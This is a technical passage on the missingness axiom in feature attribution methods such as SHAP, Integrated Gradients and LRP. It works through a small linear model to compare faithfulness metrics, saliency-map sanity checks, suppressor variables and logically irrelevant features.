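Many SHAP users supply a background dataset, such as a sample of the training data, as the baseline, so v(S) is an average over its rows. Because the Shapley formula is linear in v, a feature's score is the mean of its Shapley values computed with each row as the baseline.

For the small model, suppose the background is the four inputs that occur in the data. Two of these rows have x2 = 0, the same as the input being explained, so x2 scores 0 against them. The other two have x2 = 1, so x2 scores 3·(0 − 1) = −3 against them, and its average score is −1.5. Feature x1 scores 2 against half of the rows and 0 against the other half, so its average is 1. The scores are (1, −1.5, 0), the same as with the mean baseline, because the model is a weighted sum.

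A feature is now certain to get a zero only if its value matches every background row. If just one row in a thousand had x2 = 1, x2 would get a score of −0.003. A feature that differs from some rows can still score zero if positive and negative values from different rows cancel.

Expected gradients averages in the same way but uses Integrated Gradients for each row:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b))]

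The average is over background rows b and over values of α between 0 and 1. The gradient must stay inside the average because it may differ from row to row. Each row's term still has the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, but when xᵢ = 0 this equals −bᵢ, which is zero only for rows where the feature is also 0. The small model's scores are again (1, −1.5, 0).

Lundberg and Lee's Linear SHAP scores each feature in a weighted sum as wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). At xⱼ = 0 the score is −wⱼE[xⱼ], which is zero only if the weight or the mean is zero. Suppose a model rates reviews by adding up word weights, and "terrible" has a weight of −4. If the word appears once in 5% of the background reviews and never in the rest, its mean count is 0.05. A review without the word then gets a score of +0.2 for it, because the word lowers the average background rating by 0.2. With a baseline of 0 instead of the mean, the word would score zero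 in that review.

Lundberg and Lee also give φ₀, the output with no features present, as the model's constant term, which is correct only if the weighted feature means add up to zero. The small model has no constant term, so φ₀ would be 0 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but the output is 2. Setting φ₀ to the average output, 2.5, gives the correct total, 2.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.

### Constant features in the shap library

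According to the SHAP library's documentation, its KernelExplainer class, which runs Kernel SHAP, simulates a missing feature by replacing it with the values it takes in the background data. A background of zeros therefore sets the feature to zero. The whole training set can serve as the background for small problems. For larger ones, the documentation suggests a single reference value or a summary made by k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows. For the small model, a row of zeros gives (2, 0, 0), while the training data gives (1, −1.5, 0).

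If a feature's value is the same in every background row as in the input being explained, its exact Shapley value is zero. But KernelExplainer estimates Shapley values, by default using 2M + 2048 samples for M features. That is enough to cover every pattern of present and missing features when there are 11 features, but 12 features have 4,096 patterns. With 12 or more features, KernelExplainer by default fits its regression to only a sample of the patterns, which can give a nonzero value to a feature whose exact value is zero.

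The obvious remedy is to remove such features before fitting. In the example with a, b and c, the patterns with all features on and all features off fix the total score at 1. If we remove c, Kernel SHAP must divide this total between a and b, and it gives each its Shapley value of 1/2. The documentation doesn't describe how KernelExplainer handles features that match the whole background, but it lists a method, `varying_groups`, and an attribute, `varyingInds`, whose names suggest that KernelExplainer identifies the features that vary and fits only those.

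A separate implementation, in Apache's machine learning system SystemDS, has an explicit option to remove features that do not vary from the background. It removes them only if more than two other features remain. According to a comment in the code, the removal procedure breaks when too few features are left.

KernelExplainer can also give a feature zero because of feature selection, regardless of the background. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been `num_features(10)`, which selects ten top features. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 will score zero, including some that may have changed the output. Readers should compare a feature's value with the background column before treating its zero as evidence of missingness. Raising the limit to the full number of features can show which zeros came from the selection.

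### Zero scores away from the baseline

Feature selection can give a zero score to a feature that differs from its baseline. The Shapley value can too, when positive and negative changes in the output cancel. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both are 1, with baselines of 0, each feature raises the output by 1 when it joins first and lowers it by 1 when it joins second. These changes average to zero, so both Shapley values are zero. Occlusion gives each feature −1, because removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

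Gradient methods can miss features that oppose each other. Dejl and colleagues describe a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as the larger of 0 and 0.9·x1 − x2. Here x1 means that the patient has chest pain, and x2 that the pain worsens with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. If both are 1, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. With a baseline of 0, the methods give these scores:

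| Method | Chest pain | Worse with breathing and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The gradient is zero because small changes in either feature leave the sum negative. Integrated Gradients also gives both features zero, because the sum is negative along the whole line from the baseline. Yet removing the second feature would raise the output to 0.9. The second feature's zero is therefore a false negative if a feature counts as mattering whenever setting it to its baseline changes the output. In the fully connected networks that Dejl and colleagues examined, 49% of neurons on average took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect.

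### Conditions for a zero score

The table lists sufficient conditions for a zero score and leaves out zeros caused by cancellation or feature selection. The last column gives the scores of x1, x2 and x3 in the small model at x = (1, 0, 1).

| Method | Baseline | A feature scores zero if | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | The gradient at the input is zero | 2, 3, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, built in | Its value is 0 or its gradient is zero | 2, 0, 0 |
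| Integrated Gradients | One chosen input | Its value equals the baseline, or its average gradient along the line is zero | 2, 0, 0 with zeros; 1, −1.5, 0 with means |
| DeepLIFT | One reference input | Its value equals the reference, or its multiplier is zero | 2, 0, 0 with zeros; 1, −1.5, 0 with means |
| LRP, z-, ε- and γ-rules | 0 for every neuron | Its value is 0 (for the z-rule, if no denominator is zero) | 2, 0, 0 |
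| LRP, w²-rule on the inputs | None | All its weights into the next layer are zero | 0.62, 1.38, 0 |
| LRP, z-B rule on the inputs | Lowest value for positive weights, highest for negative | It is at the matching bound for each of its nonzero weights | 2, 0, 0 for values from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | One replacement value | Replacing it leaves the output unchanged, as it must at the baseline | 2, 0, 0 with zeros; 1, −1.5, 0 with means |
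| LIME | Replacement set by h_x | It is marked 0 and a penalty or omission removes it, or it equals its replacement and its mark is unrelated to the others in the sample | 2, 0, 0 with zeros and no penalty |
| RISE | One replacement value | The average output is zero over patterns that include it | 2, 1, 1 with zeros |
| Shapley values, one baseline | One chosen input | Its value equals the baseline | 2, 0, 0 with zeros; 1, −1.5, 0 with means |
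| Expected gradients | Background data | Its value equals every background value | 1, −1.5, 0 |
| SHAP with background data | Background data | Its value equals every background value | 1, −1.5, 0 |
| Linear SHAP | Mean of each feature | Its value equals its mean, or its weight is zero | 1, −1.5, 0 |

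## Missingness as a measure of faithfulness

Lundberg and Lee used missingness to single out one set of scores, not to test explanations. Subhash and colleagues treated it as a test in their survey of the mathematical properties of explanations, where they list it under faithfulness, among the checks that an explanation contains no false positives.

### The argument from linear explanations

In an additive explanation, a feature with the value 0 has no effect on the sum, so Subhash and colleagues conclude that it should score zero and that any other score would be a false positive.

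The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A missing feature can have any score without changing the sum, which is why the uniqueness proof needed missingness as a separate property. To conclude that the score must be 0, we must also assume that a score should equal the feature's term in the sum. This convention is sensible because people read a score as a contribution, but we learn nothing about the model from it.

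A larger difference between the explanation and the model is that a mark of 0 removes a feature's term from the explanation, but the model still receives a value for that feature and can respond to it. Suppose the small model were f = 2·x1 + 3·(1 − x2). A value of 0 for x2 would add 3 to the output, so the output at x = (1, 0, 1) would be 5. With a baseline of 0 for every feature, the output at the baseline would be 3 and the scores would be (2, 0, 0), the same as for the original model. The 3 would be included in φ₀, so no feature would get credit for it.

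The zero for x2 is justified if we assume that a feature matters to a prediction only when its value differs from the baseline. The argument then works for any model, linear or not, because replacing a value with an identical one can't change the output. But someone could instead say that a feature matters if some other value would have changed the output, and the linearity of the explanation doesn't rule this out.

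Subhash and colleagues make the assumption without stating it. Their formula follows the presence reading, but their commentary represents a missing feature by a baseline value of 0, which fits both the baseline and zero readings. Elsewhere in the survey, they call zero an arbitrarily chosen baseline and cite evidence that explanations depend heavily on that choice. If the baseline is arbitrary, then the set of features whose nonzero scores count as false positives is arbitrary too.

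### Removing the highest-scoring features

Comprehensiveness is a more direct check for false positives because it involves running the model. Subhash and colleagues credit it to DeYoung and colleagues. The tester sets the highest-scoring features to their baseline values and measures the change in output:

comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x with the top features at baseline)|

The tester also chooses what proportion of the features counts as the top. If setting all the top features to the baseline hardly changes the output, this suggests that the explanation gave high scores to features that did not matter by this test.

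DeYoung and colleagues had in mind scores that are never negative. For signed scores, one option is to rank features by absolute score. The table shows the result of doing this for the small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 at x = (1, 0, 1), and removing only the top feature.

| Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Source of the scores | Top feature | Comprehensiveness with zeros | Comprehensiveness with means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
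| 2, 0, 0 | Shapley values, zero baseline | x1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1.5, 0 | Shapley values, mean baseline | x2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3, 0 | Plain gradient | x2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Subhash and colleagues warn that the baseline has a significant effect on metrics of this kind, and here it reverses the ranking. Testing with zeros favours the scores computed with zeros, and testing with means favours those computed with means. A researcher who uses the same baseline for the method and the test therefore gives that method an advantage over its competitors. (If we ranked by signed score, x1 would come first in both sets of Shapley values, and they would tie.)

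With a baseline of 0, the plain gradient does poorly on both comprehensiveness and missingness. It ranks x2 first, but x2 is already 0, so removing it changes nothing. Comprehensiveness uses only the order of the scores, so it can fail to detect a violation of missingness. For example, the scores (2, 1.9, 0) give x2 almost as much credit as x1, but they still rank x1 first, as (2, 0, 0) does. With either set of scores, removing the top one, two or three features changes the output by 2. Averaging over several proportions, a common way to avoid choosing one, would therefore not detect the violation.

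Hsieh and colleagues proposed subset-robustness, a check that doesn't need a baseline. Subhash and colleagues also list it under "no false positives". It is the size of the smallest change to the top features that alters the model's classification, so a lower value is better. Suppose a bank approves applicants when the small model's output reaches 3, and features can take fractional values. Raising the output from 2 to 3 requires increasing x1 by 1/2 or x2 by only 1/3, so an explanation that ranks x2 first does better on subset-robustness than one that ranks x1 first. This holds at any other cutoff, because x2 has the larger weight. But to rank x2 first, an explanation must give it a nonzero score, which violates the zero reading of missingness.

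### Non-sensitivity

Nguyen and Martínez (2020) proposed non-sensitivity, which compares two lists of features. S₀ contains the features with a score of zero. S_f contains the features whose values can vary without changing the output:

S₀ = {i : φᵢ = 0}

S_f = {i : E[L(f(x), f(x with a new value for feature i))] = 0}

L measures the difference between two outputs, for example as the squared difference. The average is over randomly drawn values of feature i, with the other features fixed. Non-sensitivity is the number of features that appear on exactly one of the two lists:

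non-sensitivity = |S₀ Δ S_f|

Non-sensitivity counts both false positives and false negatives. A feature in S_f but not S₀ is a false positive, because it has a nonzero score although changing it would not affect the output. A feature in S₀ but not S_f is a false negative. A perfect explanation has a non-sensitivity of 0.

Suppose we draw each new value in the small model as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average squared change in output is then 2 for x1, 4.5 for x2 and 0 for x3, so S_f contains only x3. The table compares non-sensitivity with the zero reading, which here requires a score of zero for x2.

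| Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Source of the scores | Non-sensitivity errors | Zero reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | Shapley values, zero baseline | 1, at x2 | Satisfied |
| 1, −1.5, 0 | Shapley values, mean baseline | 0 | Violated |
| 2, 3, 0 | Plain gradient | 0 | Violated |
| 2, 1, 1 | RISE, zero baseline | 1, at x3 | Violated |
| 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 | Shapley values of the expected output given the present features | 1, at x3 | Violated |

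Subhash and colleagues write that non-sensitivity is similar to the idea behind missingness, since both require unimportant features to score zero. But the two can conflict. In the table, the scores (2, 0, 0) satisfy the zero reading but have one non-sensitivity error, while (1, −1.5, 0) have no non-sensitivity errors but violate the zero reading.

The same conflict arises whenever a feature equals its baseline and changing that feature alone could change the output. The baseline reading requires a score of zero, which non-sensitivity counts as an error, so no attribution can satisfy both. The mean baseline avoids this in the small model only because no feature equals its mean, so the baseline reading requires nothing.

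Missingness and non-sensitivity define "did not matter" differently. Under missingness, x2 did not matter because its value equals the baseline. Under non-sensitivity, x2 would not have mattered only if every other value had given the same output. The error at x2 is a false negative, so it doesn't contradict the claim that missingness prevents one kind of false positive. But it shows that satisfying missingness can produce false negatives as non-sensitivity defines them.

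Non-sensitivity isn't a reliable standard of truth either. Subhash and colleagues describe S_f as the features on which the model does not functionally depend, but their formula changes only one feature at a time, at a single input. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 (approve) for anyone with a guarantor or collateral, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both are in S_f. With baselines of 0, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, so both count as false positives under non-sensitivity. But the model would have rejected her if she had neither, so it is hard to argue that both scores should be zero.

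### Turning the axiom into a number

Non-sensitivity gives a count of errors, while missingness as an axiom is either satisfied or violated. One could turn it into a number by measuring how often a method gives nonzero scores to features at their baseline:

missingness error = (features at baseline with |φᵢ| > τ) / (features at baseline)

Here τ is a tolerance for estimation noise. Kernel SHAP needs one when it fits its regression to only a sample of the patterns. A reasonable τ would be a few times the typical variation between repeated runs. The drawback is that τ is a threshold, and testing for exactly zero was supposed to make a threshold unnecessary.

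Some estimators don't need a tolerance, at least when the model is deterministic. Sarpong and Commey describe estimating Shapley values by adding features in randomly sampled orders. If a feature is at its single baseline value, adding it never changes the output, so its estimate is exactly zero even after one sampled order. Integrated Gradients also gives such a feature a score of exactly zero, however poorly the integral is approximated, because the integral is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero.

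The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose a text model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a review contains 100 of them. With a baseline of 0, the other 9,900 words are at their baseline. If a method gives nonzero scores to 99 of these absent words, its missingness error is only 1%. But if it also gives nonzero scores to all 100 words in the review, about half of the 199 words in the explanation are missing from the text. The second figure is more informative to someone reading the explanation. When no feature is at its baseline, the missingness error is undefined (0 divided by 0), so a study would also have to report how many features were at their baseline.

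The bigger problem is that this number is a poor guide to which method is better. The six methods that Lundberg and Lee unify all satisfy missingness, so they would tie at 0% apart from estimation noise. In the small model with a baseline of 0, x2 is the only feature at its baseline. The error is 0% for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values, and 100% for the plain gradient, RISE and LRP's w²-rule. This separates the methods whose formulas guarantee a zero from the rest, which we could have done by reading the formulas. To compare the methods that tie, researchers need cases where the formulas don't determine the result in advance, such as irrelevant features planted in the data.

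Sarpong and Commey similarly say that checking local accuracy, which they call completeness, is trivial for methods that satisfy it as an axiom. They list missingness as an axiom, but they don't include it among the nine axioms on which they compare methods or the dozen evaluation metrics in their summary.

A missingness error would be more useful for finding mistakes in code. If a programmer implemented the misprinted DeepLIFT formula from the previous section, x2 would score 6 instead of 0 and the error would be 100%. DeepLIFT satisfies the axiom in theory, so a clear violation would suggest a mistake in the implementation.

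### Citing the axiom and measuring faithfulness

Recent papers cite missingness as a reason to trust a method and then measure something else. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* compares six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It treats each video frame and each word as a feature, and it gives missingness as one of three desirable properties that lead to Shapley values. Its main metric, Modality Contribution, is the share of the total absolute feature scores that comes from the video, the question or the answers. For the model FrozenBiLM on the EgoSchema dataset, the shares were 0.09 for the video, 0.33 for the question and 0.58 for the answers.

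These shares measure how much the model relied on each part of the input, not whether missing features scored zero. Every frame and word is present at the start, so under the presence reading no score has to be zero. Under the baseline reading, a frame that was already entirely black would count as missing, because the experiment masks frames by setting their pixels to zero. A nonzero score for such a frame would increase the video's share, since the metric adds absolute values. A missingness check could therefore be relevant to the result, but Modality Contribution doesn't separate these frames from the others.

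Sarpong and Commey's sample report for a credit-risk model with 14 features lists missingness among the axioms that TreeSHAP, the fast method for decision trees, satisfies. The baseline is a set of 1,000 rows from the training data, so missingness guarantees a score of zero for an applicant's income only if that income matches all 1,000 rows, which will practically never happen. TreeSHAP may satisfy missingness, but the axiom constrains few, if any, of the scores in the report.

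For evidence of faithfulness, the same sample report gives an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the model's response to noise:

infidelity = E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a list of random amounts subtracted from the features. The sum is the change the scores predict, and the other difference is the actual change. The sample report uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

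With that noise, the small model's output changes by 2I₁ + 3I₂. The plain gradient's scores, (2, 3, 0), match this change exactly, so their infidelity is 0, the best possible value, even though they violate the zero reading. The scores (2, 0, 0) satisfy the zero reading but omit the 3I₂ term, so their infidelity is 9 · 0.1² = 0.09. Infidelity treats scores as rates of change, whereas (2, 0, 0) are contributions relative to a baseline, so low infidelity is not evidence that a method handles missing features correctly.

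Comprehensiveness is also still in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines it under the name sensitivity, and also defines sufficiency, the change in output when only the top features keep their values. The "missingness" in the title refers to how masking distorts a model's output, which is a separate problem from whether a missing feature gets an attribution of zero.

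## Unfaithful explanations that satisfy missingness

The easiest way to satisfy missingness is to give every feature a score of zero. Every missing feature then scores zero, whichever reading of the axiom we use, and there are no false positives of any other kind. But the explanation also carries no information, because it is the same for every model and every input. For the small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 at x = (1, 0, 1), it would be (0, 0, 0).

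Local accuracy excludes this explanation, because with a baseline of 0 the scores should add up to 2. It doesn't exclude an explanation that copies the input, φᵢ = xᵢ, which gives scores of (1, 0, 1). These add up to 2, and x2 scores zero, as the zero reading requires, but half the credit goes to x3, which the model doesn't use.

The copy gets the right total only by luck. At the input (0, 1, 0) its scores add up to 1, while the output is 3. We can mend this by dividing the change in output equally among the features that are 1:

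φᵢ = xᵢ · (f(x) − f(0, 0, 0)) / (x1 + x2 + x3)

If all three features are 0, every score is 0. The equal division satisfies missingness and local accuracy at every input, for any model of three features that are each 0 or 1. But it depends on only two of the model's outputs, so it gives no information about which features produced the difference between them.

Consistency does exclude the equal division. Suppose a second model also subtracts x3, so f′ = 2·x1 + 3·x2 − x3. Switching x1 on adds 2 in both models, so under consistency x1's score can't be lower in the second. But the output at (1, 0, 1) is now 1, and the equal division lowers x1's score from 1 to 1/2. This result doesn't depend on missingness, since x1 is present in both cases.

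### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation that copies the input stays the same when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, usually shown as a heatmap.

In the first test, they took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, keeping the rest intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. This network can only have memorised the labels, so a map that explains what a network has learned should look different for it than for a network trained on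 the true labels. The networks were Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and several smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient changed substantially and passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. To find out why the outline survived, they multiplied the same photograph by two unrelated lists of random numbers. The products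 still resembled each other because the photograph dominated both.

Suppose we replace the small model's weights, (2, 3, 0), with the arbitrary numbers (−1, 0.5, 4). Gradient times input changes from (2, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 4). The scores of x1 and x3 change, but x2 still scores zero, as it would with any weights. Randomising the weights therefore cannot alter the zeros that missingness requires.

In images with a black background, the zeros that missingness requires can make up most of the explanation. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier short paper by some of the same researchers, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected in a note that the zeros had inflated the similarity. Both had helped invent Integrated Gradients, one of the criticized methods. Nearly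 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero to all of them for every network. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits, using only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, which doesn't depend on the weights. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random lists gives a similar average correlation, 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

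Their objection is sound as a defence of Integrated Gradients. A black pixel should score zero against a black baseline whatever the network's weights are, so its zero is not evidence that the method ignores the weights or that it responds to them. A missingness check on an MNIST digit therefore covers only the 80% of scores that would be the same for a network with random weights.

One could leave out the factor. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without it. On images, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original maps (a measure of how alike two images look) was almost half that of the maps with the factor. On text, the explanations changed quickly with or without the factor.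 Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum over that list, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel and little of the input's pattern remains.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the method with and without the factor. Without it, the attributions for the small model are (2, 3, 0), the same as the plain gradient, which violates missingness under the zero reading. Removing the factor makes the method more sensitive to the weights, but the method no longer guarantees a zero.

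### Passing the randomisation test with noise

Neither passing nor failing the test establishes whether a method is faithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the task. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so the maps for a random network and a trained one could both highlight it, and the trained network's map would be correct.

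To separate the two, they designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation now produced different maps for the trained and random networks, and the maps highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they object that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

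Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. The test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and structural similarity depends partly on the covariance between them. Maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero on average, so they score very well. They also compared the test with occlusion, in which they replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. On the occlusion measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which probably explains part of their success on the randomisation test.

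They add that some scores should stay the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a pixel, the layers above receive no information about it, whatever their weights. In an image classifier whose upper layers they had randomised, the surface of a lake and a patch of grass remained unimportant, as in the trained network. If the small model had a lower layer that passed on only x1 and x2, a faithful explanation would give x3 a score of zero before and after we randomised the layer above. An unchanged zero can therefore come from a feature at its baseline or from a feature that the lower layers ignore, and the test can't distinguish the two.

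Combining missingness with the randomisation test doesn't close the gap, because an explanation can pass both without using the model. Suppose we draw a new random number rᵢ between −1 and 1 for every feature each time we need an explanation, and set φᵢ = xᵢ·rᵢ. Features with the value 0 score zero, which satisfies the zero reading. The signed correlation between two such explanations is zero on average, so the explanation also appears to respond to randomised weights.

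Methods that do use the model can be adjusted to do better on the test. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every possible label and let the labels compete for each pixel, removing pixels that are less relevant to the label being explained. This may well improve the maps, but passing the checks can't establish that, because noise also does well on them.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

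The explanations so far were either useless by design or crude. Shapley values are neither, but x3 still gets credit under conditional SHAP, the version whose value function is the expected output given the features present. Because x3 always equals x1 in the data, this value function takes just four values at x = (1, 0, 1):

| Features present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| x1, x3 or both | 3.5 |
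| x2 alone | 1 |
| x2 with x1, x3 or both | 2 |

Adding x2 lowers the expected output by 1.5 at every stage, and x1 and x3 share a rise of 1 equally, so the scores are (0.5, −1.5, 0.5).

The presence reading of missingness permits these scores because all three features are present. Each further copy of x1 would take an equal share of the credit. With nine copies, x1 and every copy would score 0.1, so x1 would look unimportant even though it is the only one of the ten columns that the model uses.

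Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi make a general complaint of this kind in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). Researchers justify Shapley values by their uniqueness, yet with some value functions, Shapley values give nonzero scores to features that the model doesn't refer to. Sundararajan and Najmi propose going back to a single baseline and prove a separate uniqueness result for that approach.

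Janzing and colleagues consider the copy's credit a flaw and attribute it to confusing observation with intervention. If we observe that x3 is 1, we learn that x1 is 1 too, but if we set x3 to 1 ourselves, we learn nothing about x1 and the output doesn't change. They argue that because the model's inputs cause its output, an explanation should be based on setting the present features and drawing the absent ones independently of them. This gives attributions of (1, −1.5, 0). It also requires running the model on inputs such as (0, 0, 1), which never occur in the data.

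Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither choice is right in general. For credit risk, they favor being true to the model, because an applicant who wants a better decision needs to know which inputs affect the output, and changing a copy that the model ignores would not help her. For biological discovery, they prefer the conditional version, because a scientist cares about which measurements carry information, and which of two nearly identical measurements the model uses may be an accident of training.

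The reply is convincing about usefulness but not about faithfulness. A different model, 2·x3 + 3·x2, uses the copy and ignores x1, yet it agrees with the small model on all four inputs in the data. Both models therefore have the same conditional value function and the same conditional SHAP scores, so we cannot tell from the scores which model we have.

### Suppressor variables

In the reverse case, the model uses a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose one microphone records a signal y plus background noise n, and a second records only the noise, so the inputs are x1 = y + n and x2 = n. The signal and the noise are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that returns x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly.

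The second microphone contains no information about the signal on its own, but the model cannot cancel the noise without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is marginally null but not conditionally null, because it can determine y once x1 is known. If both y and n are 1, the input is (2, 1), and with a baseline of 0 the Shapley values are 2 and −1.

Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and colleagues regard scores like this −1 as a serious problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they analyze many popular methods on a simple two-feature classification problem with correlated noise and find that most give the suppressor a nonzero importance. A doctor who saw such a score might conclude that the feature is a sign of the disease, even though the two are statistically unrelated.

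For anyone who wants to know how the model works, however, a score of zero for the second microphone would hide half of the calculation, because without that microphone the output would have been 2 instead of 1. Wilming and Haufe describe a real danger, but it comes from mistaking a statement about the model for a statement about the world.

Conditional SHAP gives the suppressor a score of 0 at some inputs but not at others, so it doesn't settle the matter. At (2, 1), x1 alone determines that the signal is 1, so the suppressor scores 0. At (1, 1), where the signal is 0, neither microphone alone changes the expected output from 1/2, but the two together lower it to 0, so each scores −0.25. A value function meant to be true to the data thus gives a nonzero score to a feature that is independent of the label. Missingness doesn't help either, because with a baseline of 0 it requires the suppressor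 to score 0 whenever the noise is 0, a condition unrelated to either side's argument.

### Logically irrelevant features

Copies and suppressors involve correlated features, but Shapley values can also behave badly when the features are independent. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have published a series of examples in which every combination of feature values has the same probability. The features are therefore independent, and it makes no difference whether we condition on the features present.

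The simplest example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, regardless of x2, and is never 1 when x1 is 0. Yet x1 has a SHAP score of 0 and x2 has 0.25. The average output is 0.75. If x1 is added first, the average rises to 1, and adding x2 leaves it there. If x2 is added first, the average rises to 1.25, and adding x1 lowers it to 1. The changes for x1 are 0.25 and −0.25, which average 0, and the changes for x2 are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25.

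The error has no upper limit. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the first two outputs with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be any number except 0. Feature x1 then always scores 0 and x2 scores α. In another example, with four features, the two that determine the prediction both score 0, while the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208.

Their judgement that x2 doesn't matter is based on a definition from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only abductive explanation is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant.

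This definition handles a case where non-sensitivity failed, the applicant who has both a guarantor and collateral. Either one alone guarantees approval, so there are two abductive explanations and both features are relevant.

In the small model at (1, 0, 1), the output is certain to be 2 only if we fix both x1 and x2. Feature x2 is therefore relevant even though its value is 0, and its attribution of 0 under a baseline of 0 is a false negative by this standard. Whether x3 is relevant under this definition still depends on which inputs we consider. It is irrelevant if we consider all eight combinations of values. If we consider only the four that occur in the data, x3 is relevant because we can infer x1 from it, so fixing x2 and x3 also guarantees the output.

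How damaging are the counterexamples? It helps to split the scores by baseline, since with independent features the SHAP score is the average over all four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

All of x2's credit comes from the comparison with (0, 0), where changing only x2 to 1 raises the output by 2. Someone defending SHAP can say that it explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, and that x2 is part of the answer because the model uses it when x1 is 0. The score is a false positive only if "did not matter" means that the feature isn't needed to guarantee the prediction. This defence of the 0.25 is reasonable, but the zero for x1 is harder to defend, because most people would take it to mean that x1 had no effect, when it has opposite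 effects that cancel.

Missingness applies to x2 in the second and fourth rows, where x2 gets a score of zero because it equals its baseline, not because it is irrelevant. In the first row, neither feature equals its baseline, so missingness doesn't constrain either score, and the irrelevant feature gets twice the score of the relevant one.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula. They keep the formula and build the value function from abductive explanations. The simplest function of this kind gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, the scores become 1 and 0 in the two-feature example and (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the small model.

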